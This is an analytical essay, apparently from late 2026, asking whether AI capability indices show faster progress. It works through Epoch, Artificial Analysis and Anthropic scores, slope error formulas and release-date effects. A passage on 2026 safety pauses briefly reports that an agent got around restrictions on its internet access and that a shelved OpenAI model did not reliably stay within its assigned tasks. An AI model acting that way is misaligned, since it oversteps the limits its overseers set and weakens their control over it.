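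A one-in-20 result is unusual but not extraordinary, particularly for forecasters who check every new release. But the 13 models the line is based on were all much closer to it, ranging from 2.2 points below (GPT-5 Pro) to 1.7 points above (o1). If the 90% interval for November were based on this scatter alone, it would extend only about 2.5 points either side of the line, and a six-point gap would be far outside it. Epoch AI's interval is wider because it also allows for errors in the scores.

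The November scores are therefore mildly or extremely surprising, depending on how far we trust them. If they are directly comparable with the scores used for the September line, the gap is much larger than any since reasoning models appeared. But part of the gap is only a change in measurement if Epoch AI's estimates for the top models have changed since September.

Short periods can also mislead. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose at 21 points a year, and a forecaster could have concluded that progress had sped up by 50%. The frontier then rose by less than one point in the four months to the end of August, leaving it almost three points below the line. GPT-6 Astra brought it back above the line in September.

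The apparent rate up to November depends just as much on the starting point. The frontier rose at 27 points a year, almost twice the trend, from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2, and at 19 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2. Neither rate is a good forecast for 2027, because both are measured up to the highest point so far.

### How Epoch's scores change between editions

Epoch AI estimates the abilities of all models and the difficulties of all benchmarks together, so new results can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. Epoch says in its guide to the index that these changes may be slight. But a two-point change equals almost two months of progress at the current rate, and a third of the gap we are trying to explain.

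The top models' scores have changed by about that much in 2026. When Fable 5 took the lead in June, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch AI listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in the analysis of December 2025 data to 153.1 in the September edition, while GPT-5.2's rose from 152.0 to 153.3, putting it ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

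GPT-6 Astra matters most here because it came out between the September fit and the November models. Its score was 167 at release, 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 later. The rise from 167 to 169 more than doubles its distance from the September line, though the model had not changed.

If Fable 5.2's score includes the same two-point shift, its real distance from the September line is about four points, or three and a half months of progress. If the shift was three points, as Lee's figure would suggest, the distance is about three points, or two and a half months. Both distances are larger than any earlier gap above the line, but smaller than the unadjusted five months.

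Comparing scores within one edition avoids the problem. In a mid-November review of Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz reports an ECI of 173.4 for that model and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked second. GPT-6.2 Astra was not yet ranked. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Carbon came out on 10 November, the day after Fable 5.2, so the previous record was at most 169.8. Fable 5.2 therefore raised the frontier by at least 3.6 points, or about three months of progress.

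That is a large step, but it has a precedent. In the September table, o1 raised the frontier by six points in December 2024, three months after o1-mini, and progress then continued at the usual rate. Fable 5.2 came about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and the trend alone would have added 2.6 points in that time. If GPT-6 Astra's later score of 169 comes from the same edition as Fable 5.2's 174, the frontier rose by five points, about twice as much as the trend predicts.

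The best check would be to re-estimate all the scores with current data, fit the line only to models released before November, and measure how far above it the November models lie. This would remove differences between editions of the index and keep the new scores from pulling the line up. Until someone does this, three to five months is a fairer estimate of the lead than exactly five.

Anthropic's safeguards may also affect the comparison. Fable 5 refused some test questions that its safeguards flagged as risky. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators using Anthropic's developer interface could either pass these questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. The two methods give different scores for the same model. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1, so some of the gain between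 versions may come from fewer refusals. This effect is probably small where evaluators passed refused questions to Opus 4.8, because it could still answer many of them.

### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a partly independent check on the ECI. It combines about ten tests of economically useful tasks, chosen by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. If Fable 5.2 did well on the ECI only because of Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks or its statistical method, it should stand out less on this index.

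Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 at its maximum setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model in September. GPT-6 Astra is tied with another model at 57, so GPT-6.2 Astra must score about 62. Fable 5.2 is therefore about eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

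The two November models are level on the ECI, but Fable 5.2 leads by about three points on this index. Its score falls by about the same amount, to 62, when it runs at the "high" setting instead of maximum effort, so the order of the two models depends partly on how much computation each one uses.

Whether these scores are above trend is much harder to say, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, an article from the Turkish public broadcaster, describes three versions of the index within about a week in September:

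| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis removed a science test on which models already scored close to the maximum, added harder tests and raised the share of private questions from 20% to 45%. The ECI accounts for such changes by estimating each benchmark's difficulty, but on the Artificial Analysis index, harder tests lower every model's score. GPT-6 Astra's score had risen again to about 57 by November, so even the September scores in version 4.3 are not comparable with Fable 5.2's 65.

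The choice of tests can also affect whether a model looks like progress. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra performed about as well on this index at launch as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. A week later, in version 4.3 of the index, Astra was six points ahead. On the ECI, Lee put it four points ahead.

Comparisons within a version still give a rough idea of the pace. In version 4.3, June's Fable 5 scored 50 and September's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, three points more in three months. In the November version, Fable 5.2 gained about eight points on GPT-6 Astra in two months. A point may not mean the same thing in both versions, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Still, progress looks faster between September and November than over the summer on this index too, so the jump on the ECI is unlikely to come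 entirely from Epoch AI's re-estimates.

The jump was uneven across individual tests. In results Mowshowitz collected, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing work, compared with 58.7% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, the score rose only from 66.4% to 67.6%. On ProgramBench, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, below Opus 5.5's 91.2%. An index combines such results into one number, so it can rise by several points because of large gains in a few areas while others do not improve.

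## The Mythos Preview jump and the releases that followed

Nobody can yet tell whether the November models' lead will last, because they have no successors. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a similar case, but later models have since been released. It scored well above Anthropic's own trend line, and some observers asked whether a much faster trend had begun. The later models' scores count against a much faster trend and fit a one-off jump, but they are too uncertain to show whether the jump was a lasting step or a temporary lead.

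### How Anthropic measured the jump

The main evidence for the jump is Anthropic's internal index, introduced in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks published with the model. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method for the ECI to a larger set of results, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both Anthropic's benchmarks and the others, so the index's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

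Anthropic looked for a change of pace using only the Claude models that had set a company record, each at its best setting. It fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios.

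| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. The later line covers only two months and one new model after Opus 4.6, so its slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score.

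Neither slope shows that the rate of progress had changed, because a one-off jump would produce similar numbers. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes figures that Anthropic published with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In those figures, the old trend is 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. If the underlying rate never changed and Mythos Preview was a one-off jump of 5.8 points, a line starting at Opus 4.5 would spread that jump over 134 days, adding 16 points a year to the slope. The total would be about 29 points a year, almost exactly what Anthropic found. A line starting at Opus 4.6 would spread the jump over only 61 days, giving a slope of about 48 points a year.

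Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the change of slope remained. It also recalculated the index for each past release date, using only the data available at the time, because a break in the trend at Mythos Preview would mean little if every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

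The greatest concern it raised was the choice of benchmarks, because most were too easy for Mythos Preview and only a few hard ones determined the model's score. Anthropic's June edition of the index puts the model's best version at 158.9, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. If the old trend line was 5.8 points below that estimate, even the lower end of the interval is about three points above the line. So the jump was probably real, but it could have been half as large as it looked.

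Anthropic left open whether the acceleration would last, writing that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models." It also had to determine the cause, because its safety policy sets a risk threshold at a dramatic speed-up of AI progress caused by automated research. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, with little help from earlier models. Most outsiders can't check this, because the company shared the details with only a few external reviewers.

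Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development, so any effect it had on the pace of research would appear only in its successors.

### How observers explained it

That spring, Todd set out four possible explanations for the jump. The first was chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and the second was an unusually large training run. He considered these two the most plausible, and either would make the jump a one-off.

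Todd's third explanation was that models had begun to learn general skills for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task on its own, using tools and correcting its mistakes. A model that can plan and correct itself over several weeks of work might need little extra skill to manage several months. If so, progress on long tasks would keep speeding up. A reader of the article objected that human careers don't work this way, because a junior programmer who can add a major feature unsupervised is still far from able to plan and lead a project that takes years.

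The fourth was a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI faster. Todd doubted that the models available before Mythos Preview had helped enough to explain the jump.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also judged that the jump was most likely an outlier, but it worked out what a faster trend would mean. At about three times the previous pace, time horizons would double every month instead of every three months. By the end of 2026, models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years, and by mid-2027 tasks that take about 300 years. A forecaster who treated this one data point as a new rate would have expected AI to transform research within a year.

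If Mythos Preview was a fluke, Anthropic's next models should return to the earlier trend, whereas a feedback loop should put each new model further above that trend than the last. Todd therefore proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases also scored above trend on the ECI.

### Why the jump was smaller on the public scale

Anthropic's chart put Mythos Preview about half a year ahead of the company's trend, but estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it only one or two months ahead of the industry trend. In an early estimate, the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, which made the jump look much smaller. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cautions that Naam appears to have used a Claude model for the conversion, and that his chart has the wrong public score for at least one older model.

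*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, reached a similar result in three ways. Running Epoch AI's public code on Anthropic's published benchmark results gave Mythos Preview a score of 160.4, about one month ahead of trend. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark and adding several that Epoch AI leaves out raised the score to 161.5, or two months ahead. Converting Anthropic's scores directly gave 161. The ranges around these estimates run from one month behind trend to four and a half months ahead.

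The biggest reason for the difference is that Anthropic compared the model only with its own earlier ones. *How good is Mythos?* lists Opus 4.6 at 155.2 on the public scale, about two points below Epoch AI's September trend line for its release date. Mythos Preview's score of 161 is about 1.4 points above the line. Anthropic gained roughly six points in two months. About 2.4 of them were progress at the industry's rate, two closed the gap to the line, and only 1.4 put the company ahead of it.

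This explains only part of the difference, since the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was also larger on Anthropic's index, at about eight points. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. A model that improved mostly at long programming tasks would then gain more on Anthropic's index. Todd would watch that index most closely because he considers those skills more relevant to automating AI research.

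The individual results suggest that coding did matter. Mythos Preview's best result on a sound benchmark was on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, where *How good is Mythos?* put it about three months ahead of trend. Epoch AI does not include that benchmark. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, below GPT-5.5 Pro's 90.1%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of command-line tasks, it was level with GPT-5.5.

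Anthropic included the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that this is a form of selection. If its researchers use those benchmarks to decide which training methods to keep, its models' scores on them may rise faster than their abilities in other areas.

Some of the difference may come from how Anthropic set its scale. Todd heard that Anthropic had given the score of 130 to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, which made all its scores too high. By July, Anthropic's chart used the original version, from June 2024. Such a correction could explain why observers read about 161 for Mythos Preview off the April chart, while Anthropic gave 158.9 in June. If so, a conversion from April's scores would be too high, but each model's distance from its trend line would stay the same because the whole scale moved down.

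The dates used in these comparisons also increase Mythos Preview's lead. Other models are dated from general availability, but Mythos Preview is dated from Anthropic's announcement, when only selected partners could use it. The announcement date is arguably better for forecasters who want to know what AI developers can build, but then other companies' unreleased models should count from an equally early date.

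### The larger jump in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, was about three months ahead.

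Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Finding vulnerabilities is a separate skill, and the evidence of a jump in it is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded in their software. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily tested data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked its code with other AI tools.

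*How good is Mythos?* had found hardly any lead in cybersecurity, with a median estimate of less than one month and a range that topped out below three months. The two studies disagree mostly because they used different tests. *How good is Mythos?* relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to its ceiling, so a much better model could not have scored much higher. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, leave more room for higher scores, and Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models on both.

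Some evaluators had tested an early version of the model that was about level with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. For exploit development, Epoch AI's estimate is the more reliable of the two estimates because it uses harder tests and the April version.

Mythos Preview's lead was seven months in cybersecurity but only one or two months overall, so the jump was concentrated in that field. It could have come from training aimed at particular skills or from a general improvement that happened to matter most for cybersecurity. Either way, the rise in cybersecurity scores is a poor guide to the pace of overall AI progress.

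The next models did not repeat the jump. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks on simulated networks. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7% two months later. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as modestly better than the preview.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored about the same as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability but was weaker at writing exploits. Anthropic reports that it produced working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts on an old version of Firefox, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 22 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity, so much of its improvement over Opus 4.8 probably came from better general skills.

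### What the later models scored

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only one point above the earlier trend line on the internal index. A reader of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research much. But Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could have helped, so the score is weak evidence for or against a feedback loop.

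Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and was also on the old trend line. Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the abilities of Mythos Preview. Both Opus models belong to a cheaper class than Mythos Preview, so their scores show that the gains had not yet spread to that class, but not whether Anthropic's best models were still ahead of trend.

Mythos 5 was a better test because it succeeded Mythos Preview directly. The table compares Mythos 5 and two later models with each pattern's predictions, which all start from Mythos Preview's score of 158.9. Under the lasting step, progress continues at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Under the temporary lead, it continues at half that rate, similar to the slowdown after an oversized run in the earlier example. Under the faster trend, it continues at 28.8 points a year, the lower of the two estimates from April.

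| Model | Release | Internal index (95% interval) | Temporary lead | Lasting step | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 160.1 | 161.3 | 163.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.9 | 162.9 | 167.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | 161.6 | 164.4 | 170.5 |

In June, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview. The old rate predicts a gain of 2.3 points, so the result almost exactly matches a lasting step up followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, as if the line had been "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump," whereas a feedback loop should have put it further above. On Epoch AI's public index, Mythos 5's twin, Fable 5, was only half a point above the September trend line.

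Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* also placed it on the higher line that began with Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw no sign of a further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive. The jump reached the cheaper Opus class within four months, so it was not specific to one model.

The Opus models gained nearly eight points between Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 5 in July, about twice what the old rate predicts. Opus was probably only catching up with gains Anthropic had already made in April, but because of this delay, anyone who followed only the Opus models could have thought that progress began to accelerate in July.

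The scores after June fit a lasting step less well and are consistent with a temporary lead. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as on roughly the same trend as its models since Mythos Preview. But it scored only 0.7 points above Mythos 5, while the old rate would have added 3.1 points over the same 12 weeks. If Mythos Preview started 5.8 points above the old line, the lead had shrunk to about 3.5 points by September.

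The scores are too uncertain to distinguish between the two kinds of one-off jump. By September, the predicted scores for the two differed by less than three points, while the uncertainty interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide. Anthropic, like Epoch AI, recalculates all its scores for each edition.

The case against a faster trend is stronger. At 67.4 points a year, Mythos 5 would have scored about 170 in June, well above its interval. At 28.8 points a year, Anthropic's best model would have reached 170.5 by September, above the interval for Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is still possible if Mythos Preview's true score was near the bottom of its range, because the September prediction would then be about 168. But none of the three later models came close to the central prediction.

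Anthropic's slope ratio is a poor way to detect such a slowdown. It includes only models that advance the company's frontier, so Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not change it. Anthropic also left out Opus 5, which had the highest central estimate the company had measured, because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. This is a reasonable way to trace a frontier, but it means that a stretch of months without a clear record can lower the ratio only once the next record arrives.

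Anthropic chooses the benchmarks behind these internal scores, keeps most of them private and decides which models count as records. It also has an interest in the answer, because a dramatic speed-up from automated research would mean its models had crossed a risk threshold in its safety policy.

Two outside checks offer some support for its conclusion. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and found the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, but it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and relied partly on information from Anthropic. Epoch AI's public index, which is more independent and covers every major developer, also stayed flat over the summer before GPT-6 Astra.

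## What two results close together can and cannot show

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November 2026, and both score 174 on the ECI. Matching scores from two rival companies strengthen the case that the frontier is above the old trend line, but they are almost no evidence of how fast the frontier is now rising.

### The error of a slope

The slope of a line through two scores is the difference between them divided by the time between them. Each score has a standard error σ, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has an error of √(σ² + σ²), or √2·σ. Dividing by the time between the scores, Δt, gives

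error of the slope = √2·σ/Δt

If each score has an error of one point and the two results are two months (a sixth of a year) apart, the slope between them has an error of 1.41 × 1 × 6, or about 8.5 points a year. If the results are eight days apart, the error is about 65 points a year.

A standard error of one point is optimistic for the newest models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide. A 90% interval normally spans about 3.3 standard errors, so the standard error on that score is about two points.

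| Time between the scores | Slope error if σ is 1 point | Slope error if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 65 points a year | 129 points a year |
| 2 months | 8.5 | 17 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Suppose the scores of two models two months apart imply a rise of 28 points a year, twice the old rate of 14. If each score has a standard error of two points, the new rate is less than one standard error above the old one. The models would have to be almost five months apart for a doubled rate to be two standard errors above the old one.

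The two November models are eight days apart and both score 174 after rounding, so the slope between them is zero. But rounding could hide a difference of almost a point, which over eight days comes to about 46 points a year. The zero slope therefore doesn't show that AI progress stopped in November.

Waiting longer reduces the error in the slope more than adding models does. A third model released exactly halfway between the other two doesn't reduce the error, because its score moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. Ten models spread evenly over the same period cut the error by only 30%, whereas doubling the period cuts it in half. The old trend of 14 points a year is well established mainly because its 13 models cover 21 months. If each score has an independent error of two points, that slope is accurate to about one point a year.

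The height of the frontier is much easier to measure because it doesn't involve dividing by a short time. If each score has an error of two points, the average of two scores has an error of 1.4 points (σ/√2), however close together the models came out. The November models are about six points above Epoch AI's September line, more than four times that error. Even if changes between editions of the index account for half the gap, the remaining three points are about twice the error. A second model with the same score also makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's benchmark results were due to luck.

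### How the rate depends on the starting point

Forecasters can avoid relying on two results eight days apart by measuring from an older model, but the rate then depends on which model they choose. The rate of improvement to Fable 5.2 is 19 points a year measured from GPT-5, 22 from GPT-5.5 Pro, and 27 from Fable 5.

The later the starting model, the higher the rate, as on a curve that keeps getting steeper. But as with Mythos Preview, a one-off jump would produce nearly the same pattern:

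measured rate = g + J/Δt

where g is the unchanged old rate, J is the size of the jump and Δt is the time since the starting model. A jump of six points adds about five points a year when spread over the 15 months since GPT-5, and more than 14 when spread over the five months since Fable 5. In a faster trend, every starting point after the change would give roughly the same rate. The errors are too large to use this as a test, since the rate from Fable 5 is uncertain by almost seven points a year.

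The three rates also mix two editions of the index, because the starting scores come from September and Fable 5.2's score comes from November. This affects the rate from GPT-5 least, because GPT-5's score is one of the two that fix the scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as new benchmarks are added.

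GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 have no such protection. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by two points between its release and November, and if theirs rose by the same amount, the rates change as follows:

| Starting model | Rate with September starting score | Rate if that score rose by two points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (fixed at 150) | 19 points a year | 19 points a year |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 22 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27 | 23 |

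The two-point correction removes much of the apparent steepening. Its size is a guess for these models, but re-estimated scores could account for a large part of the difference between 19 and 27.

We can also use the two fixed scores to compare longer periods. The frontier rose at 17.7 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and only slightly faster, at 19.1, from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. However, the earlier period includes the 4.7-point jump that came with reasoning models. Without it, the earlier rate is about 13.5, and the later period looks over 40% faster. Progress therefore seems to have sped up substantially only if we remove the jump from the earlier period and leave a possible jump in the later one.

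Starting points matter just as much within a single edition. In the September table, the rate up to Fable 5 is 15 points a year measured from GPT-5, 18 from GPT-5 Pro and 6 from GPT-5.5 Pro. Rates between consecutive record-setting models vary even more, from under 2 points a year (GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro) to 55 (Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, which came out 16 days later). A straight line rising 14 points a year fits all 13 models to within about two points, yet only one of the 12 consecutive pairs gives a rate within five points a year of that.

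The choice of end point can also bias the measured rate of progress. A model is more likely to set a record when the error in its score is positive. If two models are equally capable and each score has an independent standard error of two points, the higher score will on average be 1.1 points too high. With five equally capable models, the highest will be 2.3 points too high. Measuring from an ordinary model to the newest record therefore tends to exaggerate the rate, and the next model will often look disappointing even if progress hasn't slowed.

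### Why two companies' results are not independent

The calculation for the average of two scores assumed that their errors are independent. To see how much this matters, let ρ be the correlation between the errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are always identical. The formulas become

error of the average = σ·√((1 + ρ)/2)

error of the slope = σ·√(2(1 − ρ))/Δt

Correlation between the errors in the two scores makes the slope more accurate, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared error, but it makes the height less accurate, because averaging doesn't remove that error. If σ is two points and ρ is 0.8, the average has an error of 1.9 points, so adding GPT-6.2 Astra's score to Fable 5.2's barely improves the estimate of the height. The slope over eight days still has an error of almost 60 points a year.

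The pair is also less surprising if the two models' scores are correlated. Epoch AI's prediction interval implies that, under the old trend, a single record-setting model had about a one-in-20 chance of scoring at least 174 in mid-November. If the two scores were independent, the chance of both being that high would be about one in 400. It rises to about one in 80 with a correlation of 0.5, one in 40 with 0.8, and one in 20 with perfect correlation. Nobody has published the correlation for these two models, but there are several reasons to expect it to be high.

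The most direct reason is that Epoch AI estimates both scores from many of the same benchmarks. If it overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, every model that does well on that benchmark gets too high a score. The fixed scores of 130 and 150 don't prevent this at the top of the scale. The November models are 24 points above GPT-5, more than the 20 points between the two fixed scores, so a small error in how the scale stretches beyond 150 would move both models' scores in the same direction.

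Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by removing some at random and estimating the trend again, repeating this 100 times. In 95% of cases, the estimated frontier rose between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or roughly 10 to 15 points on the public scale. The estimates consistently showed a rise, but its speed varied by about a fifth in either direction.

Both companies may also target the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is about three points on the public scale and half of the November gap. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, but if real, it would raise both companies' scores together.

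Some of the shared causes are real improvements. AI developers buy chips from largely the same suppliers, so a new generation of hardware can let several of them do larger training runs within a few months of each other. They also hire each other's researchers and learn from each other's published work. In these cases both models are better, but they are not separate evidence for a lasting change, because one hardware upgrade can cause a one-time improvement in both.

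The companies also react to each other. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and according to Rojas, OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies that watch each other's prices this closely probably watch each other's release dates too. If OpenAI chose its date partly in response to Anthropic, the short gap between the releases reflects competition rather than the pace of research.

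Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores adds another kind of dependence. An analyst who sees two high scores in November will naturally try a breakpoint in late summer, when the frontier was low. Anthropic's two breakpoints for Mythos Preview were only ten weeks apart but gave speedups of 1.9 and 4.3 times. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at one date has a 40% chance of at least one across ten independent dates. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but a significance test that ignores the search for a breakpoint will still overstate the evidence.

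Deciding to look for a change at all can have the same effect, because few people would be asking whether the trend had changed if the November models had scored 168. About seven models a year set a new ECI record between late 2024 and mid-2026. If each had an independent one-in-20 chance of exceeding its prediction interval, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one doing so in a given year.

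### Why release dates mislead

A trend line uses the date on which a company released a model, but the company may have finished it weeks or months earlier. If this delay is always the same, the line simply moves to the right and its slope stays correct. If the delay changes, so does the apparent rate:

apparent rate = g·(1 + (d₁ − d₂)/Δt)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the delays before the earlier and later release, and Δt is the time between the releases. Suppose a company releases one model three months after completing it and the next model one month after completing it, with the two releases two months apart. It completed the models four months apart, so the second reflects four months of progress over the first. A chart based on release dates shows the same gain in two months, so progress appears twice as fast as it was.

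Delays changed a good deal in 2026 because of safety incidents. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused RL for two weeks in August on models meant for deployment and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks.

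GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore include progress that the public would otherwise have seen in October. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, a rate of 24 points a year. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out midway between them with a score midway between theirs, the chart would show the same total gain as two ordinary steps of 2.5 points instead of one large step in November.

A company that shelves a finished model can put its improvements straight into the next one, but a pause in training delays the improvements themselves. Researchers can still prepare data and test ideas on smaller models during the pause. Once training resumes, the company can apply that work quickly, and scores may rise faster than usual for a few months. Outsiders don't know how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's training took place before, during or after the pauses.

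The pauses may help explain why the frontier rose so little over the summer and so much in the autumn. But a company that resumes normal work after a pause should return to the old trend line, not end up six points above it, so something else must explain why the November scores were so high.

Companies may now be releasing models sooner after finishing them. If the usual delay fell permanently by two months, public scores would move 2.3 points above the old trend line and then continue rising at the old rate. The gain would last, even though the research had not changed. The safety pauses of 2026 make shorter delays less likely, at least for OpenAI.

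A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, gives a rough idea of how long development takes. Artificial Analysis lists April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives 18 May for the successor model. The two cutoffs are therefore between two and a half and seven weeks apart, although OpenAI released the models almost 11 weeks apart. GPT-6.2 Astra came out six months after its cutoff, and GPT-6 Astra four to five months after its own.

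If we date the two models by their pretraining data cutoffs instead of their releases, the five-point gain between them works out to between 39 and about 100 points a year. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of progress, because RL can continue for months after the pretraining data ends. But the same two scores can give rates from 24 to about 100 points a year, depending on which dates we use.

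It is unclear when outsiders first had access to Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Denar.mk's North Macedonian article *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners had been using a preview for some time before 9 November. If they received it a month earlier and we date the model from then, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the model was more than seven points above the September line instead of six.

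### How often a detection test raises false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested how well the ECI method detects a faster trend when the right answer is known. They created artificial models whose true abilities rose along a straight line until a chosen date, then rose two, four or eight times as fast. A typical setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. The models' true abilities varied randomly around the trend by 0.05 units, or about 1.2 points on the public scale, which is close to the scatter of real record-setting models around Epoch AI's September line.

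Each artificial model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from these results alone, as they would with real data. They then fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, using software to locate the breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later line was steeper than the earlier one by more than a set factor.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the test detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months, and fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up.

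Two to three months would be remarkably short, given how large slope errors are over such periods. The test can work that quickly because it is easily set off, even by chance. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the test raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

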